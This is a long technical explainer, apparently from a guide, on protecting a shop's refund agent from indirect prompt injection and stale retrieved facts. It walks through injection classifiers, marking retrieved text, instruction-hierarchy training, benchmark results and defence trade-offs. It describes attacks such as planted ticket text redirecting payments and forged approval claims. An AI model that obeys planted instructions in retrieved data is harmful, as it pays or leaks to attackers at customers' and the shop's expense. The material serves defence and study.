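An injection classifier is a model that estimates how likely a passage is to contain instructions aimed at an AI system. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software can discard the passage, remove the suspect sentences or stop the agent. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most published detectors for agents are ordinary language models prompted to check whether the data contains an injection.

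The shop could run the classifier when it indexes a ticket or each time the retriever returns one. Checking at indexing takes less computation, because the software checks each passage once however often the agent retrieves it. Checking at retrieval also covers live web pages and tool results, which never enter the index. It also lets the classifier compare the passage with the customer's question, which makes it easier to recognise that a demand for payment is out of place in an answer about lamp fittings.

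A classifier catches blatant commands but has more trouble with business documents that legitimately contain instructions. A shop's policy page may say "refund the customer in full if the carrier confirms the damage", and an agent handling refunds should follow it. The same sentence in a customer's ticket could be an attack. The classifier can't tell these cases apart by wording alone, so it should also receive the document's source.

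### Why most alarms are false

A classifier that sounds accurate can still produce almost nothing but false alarms, because hostile passages are rare. Suppose that 1 passage in 10,000 is malicious, and that the classifier catches 95% of malicious passages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among a million passages, the numbers are:

```
malicious passages               100
  flagged (95%)                   95
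clean passages               999,900
  flagged (1%)                 9,999

share of alarms that are real  =  95 / (95 + 9,999)  =  0.94%
```

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 flags a real attack. Someone reviewing the alarms would read more than a hundred harmless passages for each attack and probably soon stop reading carefully. The next table keeps the classifier's detection rate at 95% and varies the other assumptions.

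| Malicious passages | Clean passages wrongly flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 48.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 49.0% |

The last row is a reason to concentrate on risky sources. If attacks are much more common in tickets from new accounts than elsewhere, the shop can review alarms from those tickets, and a much larger share of them will be real. Running a second classifier on whatever the first one flags would also help. Under the original assumptions, and with the same accuracy for both, about 47% of the remaining alarms would be real. That figure assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they learned from similar examples.

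Automatically discarding flagged passages avoids the need for review, but it also removes some good passages. If the retriever returns ten clean passages and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean passages at random, almost one search in ten loses at least one good passage. Sometimes that passage will be the current refund policy. A less drastic option is to let the agent read the flagged passage but require staff approval for any refund in that conversation. A false alarm then delays a refund, but the agent can still read the policy.

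### Marking retrieved text as data

Whatever gets through the classifier joins the model's input. At this point, software can label the text so that the model is more likely to treat it as information and not as a request. The shop could wrap each ticket like this:

```
BEGIN RETRIEVED TEXT 7f3a91    source: customer ticket 8841
The vase arrived in two pieces. The courier had left it in the rain.
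END RETRIEVED TEXT 7f3a91
```

The system prompt would tell the model that text between these lines comes from outside and not to follow instructions in it. The code 7f3a91 is random and changes with every request, so someone who wrote a ticket last week can't have included a matching end line. Ji and colleagues describe two published methods based on this idea, one with unpredictable separators and one with coded tags for each source. Another method places the risky text further from the user's request, because models tend to give more weight to recent text.

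Marking untrusted text adds only a few tokens and works with any model. But the model still reads everything between the markers, and nothing prevents it from following instructions there.

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers found a much better solution. Suppose a website builds a database command by pasting a customer's name into it:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
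```

A customer who types a quotation mark followed by more database code can change what the command does. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately:

```
command:  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?
value:    whatever the customer typed
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the value, so it can only treat what the customer typed as a name to look up, even if the text looks like code.

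A language model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the retrieved ticket as one sequence of tokens and processes them all with the same network. No separate step fixes which tokens are commands before the model reads the rest. Whether the model obeys a sentence depends on patterns learned in training. A marker that labels text as untrusted is also part of the input, so it can influence whether the model obeys that text but can't guarantee that it won't.

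Adding a second input channel for documents wouldn't be enough, because documents still have to affect what the agent does. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, but the shop's agent must interpret the policy page's limit of 100 dollars and apply it. The agent has to take information about refunds from a document without letting the document determine whom it pays, which is difficult because no fixed grammar separates the two. Stronger guarantees have to come from software outside the model, which a later section covers.

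### Training the model to rank its instructions

Training can make a model more likely to respect the distinction that markers draw. In the instruction hierarchy, a method that Ji and colleagues attribute to Wallace and colleagues, developers generate examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, then train the model to prioritize the system prompt over the user and the user over tool results. The model should ignore lower-ranking instructions only when they conflict with higher ones, because a model that refused everything in a document would be useless.

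A related method, SecAlign, trains the model on inputs that contain an injection, each paired with two responses. One response answers the user and the other obeys the injection. Training raises the probability of the first response relative to the second.

Ji and colleagues tested Meta's version of SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Across three sets of attacks, it reduced the success rate from 45.9% to 11.8%. The training did not make the model less useful, since it completed 29.9% of ordinary tasks afterward and 28.9% before, but both rates are low. Ji and colleagues think the remaining failures may be due to the training data, which consisted mainly of retrieved documents, whereas the attacks arrived in tool results. A shop agent reads both, so its developer should test attacks through each separately.

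The companies that build the leading models now train them against automated attackers. In December 2025, OpenAI retrained the model behind its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, after its own tests found a new class of prompt injection. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), the company warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon.

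Training requires no extra work from the shop and protects against attacks at every stage of a conversation. But the shop can't inspect what the model learned, and it may have to repeat its tests whenever it changes models. Ranking sources also does little against an instruction that conflicts with no other. For example, a ticket might say that for every damage claim, the agent must send a copy of the order to a certain address, when neither the system prompt nor the customer has told the agent otherwise.

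### How researchers measure obedience

InjecAgent, which has 1,054 cases, was the first widely used test of prompt injection in agents. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in 24% of cases. When Ji and colleagues ran the test on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o with no added defence, the model followed them in only 2.7% of cases, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

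AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is harder and more realistic. It simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace, with 74 tools and 97 ordinary tasks in total. Each of its 629 security tests combines one of those tasks with an attacker's goal and puts the attacker's text in data that a tool returns. In one banking test, the user asks the agent to refund $10 to a friend. The agent looks up recent transactions to find the friend's account, and one entry contains an instruction to pay someone else.

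When the agent finishes, software examines the simulated bank or inbox to see what changed. A model that promises to make the payment but never calls the tool therefore doesn't count as a success for the attacker. AgentDojo reports three measures:

- the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- the share that it completes correctly during an attack
- the attack success rate

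All three are necessary. An agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, and one that abandons the refund as soon as it sees something suspicious would protect the bank but leave the customer unpaid.

The wording of planted text strongly affects how often a model obeys it. On AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues found that the same GPT-4o model obeyed between 3.7% and 47.7% of the time, depending on which of four standard templates the attacker used.

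### Where the planted text appears

AgentDojo and InjecAgent don't measure whether an agent is more vulnerable early or late in a task. Rashidi tested this with 20 invented scenarios, each solvable with three tool calls in a fixed order. The planted text appeared in the result of one of the first five calls. An attack succeeded if the agent then called a tool with the attacker's chosen address, file or other target.

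With GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, the success rate fell from 60% at the first call to zero at the fourth. In most of the later runs, the agent finished its task before it reached the planted text, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the model became more resistant. Rashidi recorded how often this happened, which makes it possible to work out how often the model obeyed the planted text when it did read it.

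| Planted text in the result of | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Runs in which the agent obeyed | Success rate over all runs | Success rate among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second call | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third call | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth call | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth call | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Between the first and second calls, the rate among runs that reached the text hardly changed. It may fall after that, but seven runs or fewer per row are too few to tell. Rashidi notes that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. Doing so would be risky for an agent with longer tasks, which reads many more results before it stops. The shop's agent looks up the order after searching the policy pages and tickets, so it would still read a hostile delivery note late in the conversation.

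Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instructions in none of the 100 attacked runs. It resisted some of the planted text, but it was also less likely to call tools, so it never read some of it. Developers should distinguish between these two effects, because an agent can also avoid attacks by skipping lookups that its task requires.

Rashidi's results on limiting the number of turns are harder to use. The summary describes the success rate as stable across limits of three, five and seven turns, but an overview of the experiments lists 10% for three turns and 65% for the other two limits. The 460 trials cost less than 36 cents in total model fees, so a developer could easily repeat them with the model and limits that an agent will use.

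### Rates for recent models

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The companies use different tests, so one company's percentages aren't comparable with the other's.

OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 in August 2026 with results from GPT-Red, a model that it trained to generate attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that planted text succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against the Sol version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. When the attack came from the user instead, Sol failed only about 0.05% of the time. Planted text may succeed more often because an agent has to use what it reads in documents, while a user who tries to override the system prompt creates a more obvious conflict. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly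 more resistant than Sol to jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get around the model's rules, but that improvement may not carry over to attacks planted in retrieved documents.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, 20 hostile tickets would give the attacker a 54% chance of at least one success. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 suggest that this calculation is too pessimistic, but that repeated attempts do increase the risk. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have been almost 100%, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. With Anthropic's added safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.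 In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without any safeguards.

Safeguards around the model made a larger difference for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, as a browser agent, the model gave in to 31.5% of hijacking attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that uses the model through its own software may not have those safeguards, so it should find out which figure applies.

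Newer models are not better on every test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised the card for putting this under a reassuring headline. Both descriptions can be accurate because they rest on different tests. For a shop agent, the most relevant test is the one whose tools and documents are most like the shop's.

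Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, described the model as the company's most robust so far on the external injection benchmark. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. That weakness could matter to the shop even if the model ignores crude commands, because an attacker could forge a ticket saying that a manager has approved the refund.

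### What the defences cost

Ji and colleagues compared published defences on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and the larger Agent Security Bench. The table gives their results with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The attack column combines results from all three sets, except that Progent's figure excludes InjecAgent. The last two columns come from AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, run without an attack.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens, compared with no defence |
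|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.7% | 80.4% | 1× |
| LlamaFirewall | A second model checks whether the agent's actions fit the task | 9.1% | 77.3% | 2× |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need | 4.6% | 70.1% | 0.7× |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 2.7% | 72.1% | 6.7× |
| Task Shield | Other models check each call against the user's request and correct the agent | 0.4% | 83.5% | 63× |
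| CaMeL | Separates the model that plans from the model that reads outside text | 4.8% | 59.8% | 0.6× |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first and flags departures from the plan | 0.1% | 37.1% | 0.5× |
| Progent | Enforces handwritten rules on tool calls | 0% | 72.2% | 1× |

Every defence prevented most of the attacks, but they differed greatly in how many ordinary tasks the agent completed and how many tokens and how much time it used. IsolateGPT stopped almost all of the attacks but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. Task Shield completed slightly more tasks than the unprotected agent, but it used 63 times as many tokens and took more than three times as long. A bank might accept that overhead for large transfers, but for a 64-dollar lamp, the shop would probably do better to send doubtful cases to staff.

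Ji and colleagues switched off the parts of CaMeL that require manual configuration, so a careful installation might do better than the table shows. Progent had an advantage because its handwritten rules drew on considerable knowledge of the tests. When a model wrote the rules instead, 4.6% of attacks succeeded. The attack column depends heavily on Agent Security Bench, the largest of the three sets, in which the attacker's tools closely resemble legitimate ones. On AgentDojo alone, 1.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 2.4% against Tool Filter.

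Most of the defences that inspect the agent's work raised false alarms about 10% of the time, and Ji and colleagues consider this the main reason those agents completed fewer tasks. Task Shield raised many more false alarms, but they did not reduce the number of tasks completed, because it responds by prompting the agent to return to the user's request instead of stopping it. The shop could use the same response without adopting the rest of the design. If a classifier flags a ticket, the software can repeat the customer's request to the model and let it continue with the refund tool switched off until staff have looked at the case.

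All the attacks in the table used fixed templates that were not adapted to the defence. Attackers who do adapt defeat many published filters, including 12 defences in a study by Nasr and colleagues that Ji and colleagues cite. A developer should therefore treat the attack column as a best case for the defence, and decide which tools to give the agent assuming that some hostile text will reach the model.

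## Keeping superseded facts out of the agent's context

The shop's staff wrote the old policy page, and it was accurate when they published it. Because it contains no instructions to an AI system, filters that look for injected commands will let it through, and the model may read the old refund limit of $200 instead of the current $100.

### Why similarity search can't pick the current version

A customer's question usually names a subject without stating the value, as in "How much can you refund for a damaged chair?" The shop's old and new policy pages differ only in that amount (200 or 100), so they match the question about equally well, and tiny differences in score decide which comes first. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a policy changes from 30 days to 60 and both versions have almost the same similarity to the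 question.

No cut-off on embedding similarity can reliably separate a statement that updates a stored fact from one that repeats it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) found that contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original statement, while duplicates had 0.80. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

Sometimes the new document doesn't appear in the search results. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a search to check whether a drug's approval is still valid. The search returns the approval but misses the recall notice because the notice uses different words. The shop could have the same problem if a manager lowered the refund limit in a memo about "supervisor sign-off for goodwill payments". The agent would find only the old page and see no conflict.

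### How old text stays available

Index lag is the delay between a change to a document and the matching update to the index. According to *LiveVectorLake* (2026), many production systems update the index in hourly or daily batches. Even when software indexes each change immediately, the new passages may take seconds or minutes to become searchable. Until then, the agent can find only the old version.

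A different fault occurs when the software adds a new version of a document without removing the old one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting every passage of a document before inserting the revised text, so that no old fragments remain. This works only if the software can match the new version to the old one. If staff publish "Refunds 2026" as a new page and forget to remove "Refunds 2025", the index will contain both. Archived documents can cause the same problem, so *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing agents' documents, limits its search to documents marked as published.

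The shop can fix both faults in its own index. It has much less control over a web search service, which may answer from a stored copy of a page that has since changed.

### Outdated answers from AI search services

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured how long search services keep copies of web pages. Between September and November 2026, they put test pages on their own web servers, changed them, and asked the services about them again. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes. Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more.

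Every 45 minutes for about three days, they also asked for public figures that only rise, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

A website can send a Cache-Control header, which sets how long other software may reuse a copy of the page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely ignored it. From 17 October, Anthropic's service refetched test pages that carried the strictest setting, `no-store`, so these results may date quickly. Even after OpenAI's service had downloaded an updated page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old content.

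The services also cache errors. When a test page failed and then recovered, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken throughout the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. An agent could therefore tell a customer that a delivery company's claims page doesn't exist, hours after the company restored it.

Anthropic's API shows developers when it fetched a page and lets them request a fresh copy. Chen and colleagues found neither feature for OpenAI or xAI. If the shop's refunds depend on a delivery company's rules, it is safest to download that page directly and record the time. This requires extra code for each site, so it suits a few important pages better than open-ended research.

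### Putting the newest result first

When old and new versions of a fact are both in the index, the obvious fix is to sort them by date. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The facts and their dates came from Wikidata, a public database, so the correct answers didn't depend on any system in the test. Murshed used 424 facts to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them.

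The software stored each version of a fact as a sentence, in the order the facts changed. For example, one fact had the versions "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and the question was which team he currently plays for. Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions and the current version first for 46.4%. Taking the two most similar sentences and putting the newer one first raised the share of questions with a correct first result to 92.5%.

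But sorting didn't remove anything, so the top five results contained both a current and an outdated version for 97.4% of questions, the same share as before. Murshed calls this contamination, and measured its effect by giving the top five results to two models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6.

| Method | Current version first | Old and new versions in top five | Qwen correct, no dates shown | GLM correct, no dates shown | Qwen correct, dates shown | GLM correct, dates shown |
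|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Similarity search, newer of top two first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Match by name, newest first, keep old versions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Match by name, overwrite old versions | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Sorting results by date doubled the search's measured quality but lowered Qwen's accuracy by 22.9 points compared with plain search. Part of the reason may be that Qwen favoured whatever it read last. When Murshed reversed the order of the same sorted results, Qwen's accuracy was 13.9 points higher than with plain search.

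The last two rows give the clearest evidence about contamination. For each of the 468 questions, both methods returned the same first sentence and differed only in whether old versions appeared below it. Without dates, those old versions lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM's by 29.5. A developer who checked only the first result would have rated the two methods equal.

Showing the year beside each sentence removed nearly all of the difference and adds only a few tokens. The method depends on accurate dates, which an attacker can forge, as a later section discusses. Both models are well behind current ones, which may handle undated contradictions better.

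Sorting also works less well for facts that change often. It put the current version first for 96.7% of facts with two versions, but for only 53.3% of the 45 facts with three or more, because the newest version often wasn't among the two candidates. A shop that revised its refund limit every few months and never removed old pages would soon have three or more versions of that fact.

### How one old statement changes an answer

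Any extra text can distract a model, so a fair test has to compare the effect of an outdated statement with that of an unrelated one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 74 questions in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. For each question, the model received four numbered statements, including the current one, and a prompt explaining that higher numbers were newer. When the other three statements were unrelated, both models tested answered every question correctly. When the outdated statement replaced one of those three, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated value.

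When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 tokens to 512, Qwen2.5's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the current statement was always present. Many of the "current" facts in this benchmark are deliberately false, such as Thomas Kyd having written *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models' training often favoured the outdated value. No model learned the shop's refund limit in training, so the effect there may be smaller.

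Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested models on real changes in medicine, law, software and platform policies. They gave each model one outdated document per question and counted only the questions it had answered correctly without a document. The outdated documents led a Llama model to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Company agents often need this kind of instruction because their models can learn the company's policies only from documents.

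Dates helped much less in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment than in StaleBench. They showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the guidance was replaced and one after, and the answers changed only a little. When the text also gave the date the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly on both dates in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47.

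The two results are consistent because a model can pick the later version when its context includes both versions with their dates, but the old version's publication date alone doesn't show that a replacement exists. An archived policy page should therefore state the policy's end date in the text, for example "This limit applied until 30 November 2026."

### Overwriting an old fact with a new one

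Overwriting removes the contradiction before it reaches the model. When a new statement arrives, the software looks for a stored statement about the same fact and replaces it. The simplest version tested in StaleBench matched full names exactly and put the current fact first for 97.2% of questions.

That result depended on every sentence using the full name. Real documents give the full name "Marcelo Ebrard" once and then use "Ebrard". Murshed repeated the test, shortening names in later statements wherever possible.

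| How the software decides that two statements concern the same fact | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Embeddings similar enough | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Approximate spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of known short names | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Approximate spelling, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| List of known short names, also applied to the question | 99.4% | 91.2% |

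Exact matching failed because the software filed "Ebrard" as a new person and left the old fact in place. Embedding similarity, which many memory products use, also lost more than 30 points. Applying the same name matching to the question improved results without extra model calls. However, these tests gave the software a list of the 468 subjects it would be asked about. With 2,995 names on the list, matching approximate spellings in both statements and questions lost about 20 points.

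The shop can avoid name matching for its own rules by giving each one a permanent identifier, such as `refund_limit.damaged`. It can't do this for facts that customers mention in passing, which is one reason to look up addresses and orders in a database rather than in saved notes.

Overwriting also relies on statements arriving in the right order. When Murshed made the latest version of half the facts arrive before the older one, accuracy with exact names fell from 97.2% to 48.6%. Replacing a fact only if the new statement had a later date restored accuracy to 97.2%, but that rule failed when the dates were scrambled. The shop's software should compare the dates on which policies take effect and ask staff about any policy that lacks one.

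Memory products that advertise automatic updates may still return outdated facts. Murshed tested several memory systems on 150 facts. Graphiti correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and put the current fact first only 34.7% of the time. Using the marks in the search raised this to 83.3%. A developer can check for this problem in minutes by storing two versions of a fact and searching for it. Murshed also tested a version of ERASE, a published method, which sometimes deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention.

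### Closing old records without deleting them

Yadav's system, MemStrata, replaces facts by a fixed rule. MemStrata breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "damaged goods", "refund limit" and "$200". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, it writes an end date on the old record and links that record to the new one. Searches skip records that have ended. The rule needs no similarity cut-off and no model call.

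Yadav tested MemStrata on four sets of changing software facts, including renamed functions and new configuration values. It answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary retrieval. When the model had to give an answer, it gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and at most 3% with MemStrata. Searches took about 2.1 seconds with either method, while using a model to rerank or check the results took 16 to 18 seconds.

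The test facts followed simple sentence patterns, and each set had only 20 to 30 pairs. Yadav expects extracting facts from ordinary prose to be the harder problem. The method therefore suits a refund limit or a software version much better than a long customer email.

A fixed rule can also replace the wrong fact. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a test of agent memory, the software filed a permanent allergy under current health, then replaced it with a passing cold. The shop could make the same mistake if it stored a temporary limit for furniture under the same identifier as the general limit. If the shop keeps the old record but excludes it from ordinary searches, staff can undo the error.

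### Changes that nobody states directly

A fixed rule works only when a new value is recorded for the same fact, but some facts become outdated without one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second statement doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning that person's commute should take the injury into account.

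Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios with three questions each. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, another assumes that it does, and the last makes an ordinary request that depends on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing systems tested, answering 55.2% of the questions correctly overall. In the easier scenarios, where both statements concern the same fact, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those that assumed the old fact still held.

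Customers often make assumptions like this, as in "You refund up to $200 without approval, so please refund my chair." An agent may accept the customer's figure even if it would give the correct limit when asked, so the shop's software should look up the limit whatever the customer says.

LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of questions of the first two types. But when it stored new evidence and found the matching old entry, it classified that entry as needing an update only 3.3% of the time.

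Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, in which a model reviews related memories whenever new information arrives and can mark them as outdated or uncertain. With GPT-4o mini, CUPMem raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it got only 32% to 43% of the ordinary requests right, fewer than Gemini did without CUPMem. Reviewing memories this way seems worthwhile for long-running assistants, but it isn't reliable enough to control payments.

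### What to store and when to check it

For facts that affect a tool call, the shop can keep a short record beside the indexed text:

```
key             refund_limit.damaged
value           100 USD
source          policy page "Refunds", version 8
observed_at     2026-12-01 09:05
valid_from      2026-12-01
valid_to        none
superseded_by   none
expires_after   1 hour
```

The date observed is when the software last saw the value at its source. The period of validity is when the rule applies, which may start after the date observed if the shop announces a change in advance. Software shouldn't guess these dates from vague text. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a retrieval system that tracks dates, discards expressions such as "later" because a wrong date is worse than none. It instead uses the document order that the developer supplies.

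The expiry time is how long the agent may use a value without checking whether it still holds. It should depend on the kind of fact. The shop might allow a few minutes for an order's delivery status, a day for a delivery company's claims rules, and three months for lamp-cleaning advice. People should assign important facts to these categories themselves, because the software in *Ground Truth First* put only 75% of its test facts in the expected category.

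The complete procedure has a part that runs when a document changes and a part that runs when the agent searches:

```
When a document arrives or changes:
1.  delete all passages from its previous version
2.  index the new text
3.  for each important fact, find the open record with the same key
      same value          → update observed_at
      later valid_from    → close the old record and open a new one
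      earlier valid_from  → keep the new statement as history only
      unclear date        → ask staff

When the agent searches:
4.  remove facts that have ended or have not yet begun
5.  check expired facts at their source
6.  give the model the remaining text with its dates
```

If the source is unavailable at step 5, the agent should pass the refund to staff. Filtering at step 4 is easier to add to an existing index because it needs only dates. Replacing facts at step 3 also catches old pages without an end date. A shop with a few dozen rules can manage both.

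### How often to refresh the index

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how often a stored copy will be out of date. Suppose that a fact changes at random, λ times a day on average, and that the software refreshes its copy every *T* days. The chance that the fact hasn't changed *t* days after a refresh is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives:

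```
chance that the copy is current  =  (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt  =  (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

chance that the copy is stale    =  1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)
```

For a fact that changes once every 10 days, λ is 0.1. With a daily refresh, λT is also 0.1, and the copy is stale about 4.8% of the time. With a weekly refresh, λT is 0.7, and it is stale about 28% of the time.

| Average time between changes | Refreshed hourly | Refreshed daily | Refreshed weekly | Refreshed every 30 days |
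|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.2% | 4.8% | 28.1% | 68.3% |
| 90 days | 0.02% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 15.0% |
| 1 year | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

When λT is small, the chance is close to λT/2, so refreshing twice as often roughly halves it. To keep a fact that changes every 10 days stale less than 1% of the time, the shop would have to refresh it about every five hours. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that refreshing items at random moments leaves more of them out of date than refreshing them on a regular schedule at the same average rate. In the weekly example, the chance would rise from 28% to 41%.

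Suppose the shop changes its refund limit every 90 days on average and refreshes its index weekly. The indexed limit would be wrong 3.8% of the time, always just after a change, and the old limit would stay in use for an average of three and a half days. If the shop gets four refund requests a day for amounts between $100 and $200, about 14 could go through without approval each time the limit falls from $200 to $100. With a daily refresh, the number would be about two.

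The shop can do better than either schedule because it knows when its own policy changes. Publishing a new policy page could automatically update the index, or the software could read the limit from a database for every refund. The formula is more useful for pages that other companies control. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested their assumption that pages change at random against 270 websites over more than four months, and it described real pages well.

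The formula covers only index lag. If each refresh leaves the old page in the index, the agent may still find the wrong limit long afterward. If the refresh goes through a search service that keeps copies for a day, the true delay is longer than *T*.

### Removing everything derived from a document

When the shop withdraws a policy page, parts of it may remain elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, lists logs, summaries, embeddings, saved prompts and shared memories among the places that can hold a deleted fact. If the agent has saved a note that "refunds under $200 don't need approval", deleting the page won't remove the note. To find such notes, the software needs a record of which documents each one came from, and it can't reconstruct that record after a model has combined several documents into one summary.

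Deletion is especially hard in graph-based retrieval systems, which extract people, products and other entities from documents and store the links between them, often with descriptions that a model wrote from several sources. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) reviewed 17 open-source systems of this kind and found that only five could delete a document. None of the five had documentation or tests showing that the index after deletion matched one that had never contained the document.

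Allu's own system keeps the information from each passage separate. It deleted 10% of the documents in a collection of 11,402 passages in 14 seconds, without calling a model, and the result was identical to a fresh index of the remaining documents. LightRAG, which merges descriptions, needed 3.7 hours and 2,187 model calls for the same deletion. A developer who expects to withdraw documents often should test deletion before choosing a system, since switching later means rebuilding the index.

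When an agent has derived a value from several records, it needs to recalculate that value as well as delete the old one. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with items such as a person's "important contacts", defined by how often they had met. After the definition changed, a memory system that never detected the change had the right value for 7.5% of the affected items. A system that detected nearly every change and had its model recalculate the values did no better, at 6.7%. The four open models in the main tests recalculated at most a quarter of such values correctly, while ordinary software that applied the definition got at least 91% right.

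The shop should therefore count a customer's refunds this year with a database query, not a saved note. To check that deletion works, it can put a unique phrase in a test ticket, let the agent use the ticket, delete the ticket, and then search the index, saved notes and caches for the phrase.

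## How outdated information becomes an invalid tool call

An agent can act on outdated information even with no old pages in its index. A tool may have changed since the agent downloaded its description, or an order may change while the agent is talking to the customer.

A tool call can be invalid in two ways. The tool may reject it, for example because it contains a reason code that no longer exists. Or the tool may accept it even though it is based on false or outdated information, which makes it an accepted-but-wrong call.

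### Four causes in the shop

The outdated item may be the tool's description or a value the agent uses. The agent may also receive a genuine tool result from another task or an earlier state. A record may also change after the agent reads it. In the invented shop, each of these causes can lead to either outcome.

| Cause | A call that the refund system rejects | A call that it accepts with the wrong effect |
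|---|---|---|
| Outdated tool description | The agent sends the old code `DAMAGED` | The system now expects `amount` in cents, the agent sends 64, and the customer receives 64 cents |
| Outdated value | The agent takes an order number from an old note, but the shop has since deleted that order | The agent applies the old limit of $200 and refunds $150 without asking staff |
| Result reused in the wrong task or state | The result for order 5512 turns up in a conversation about order 5530, and the agent tries to refund 5512, which the shop has closed | The same thing happens while order 5512 is still open, so the shop refunds the wrong order |
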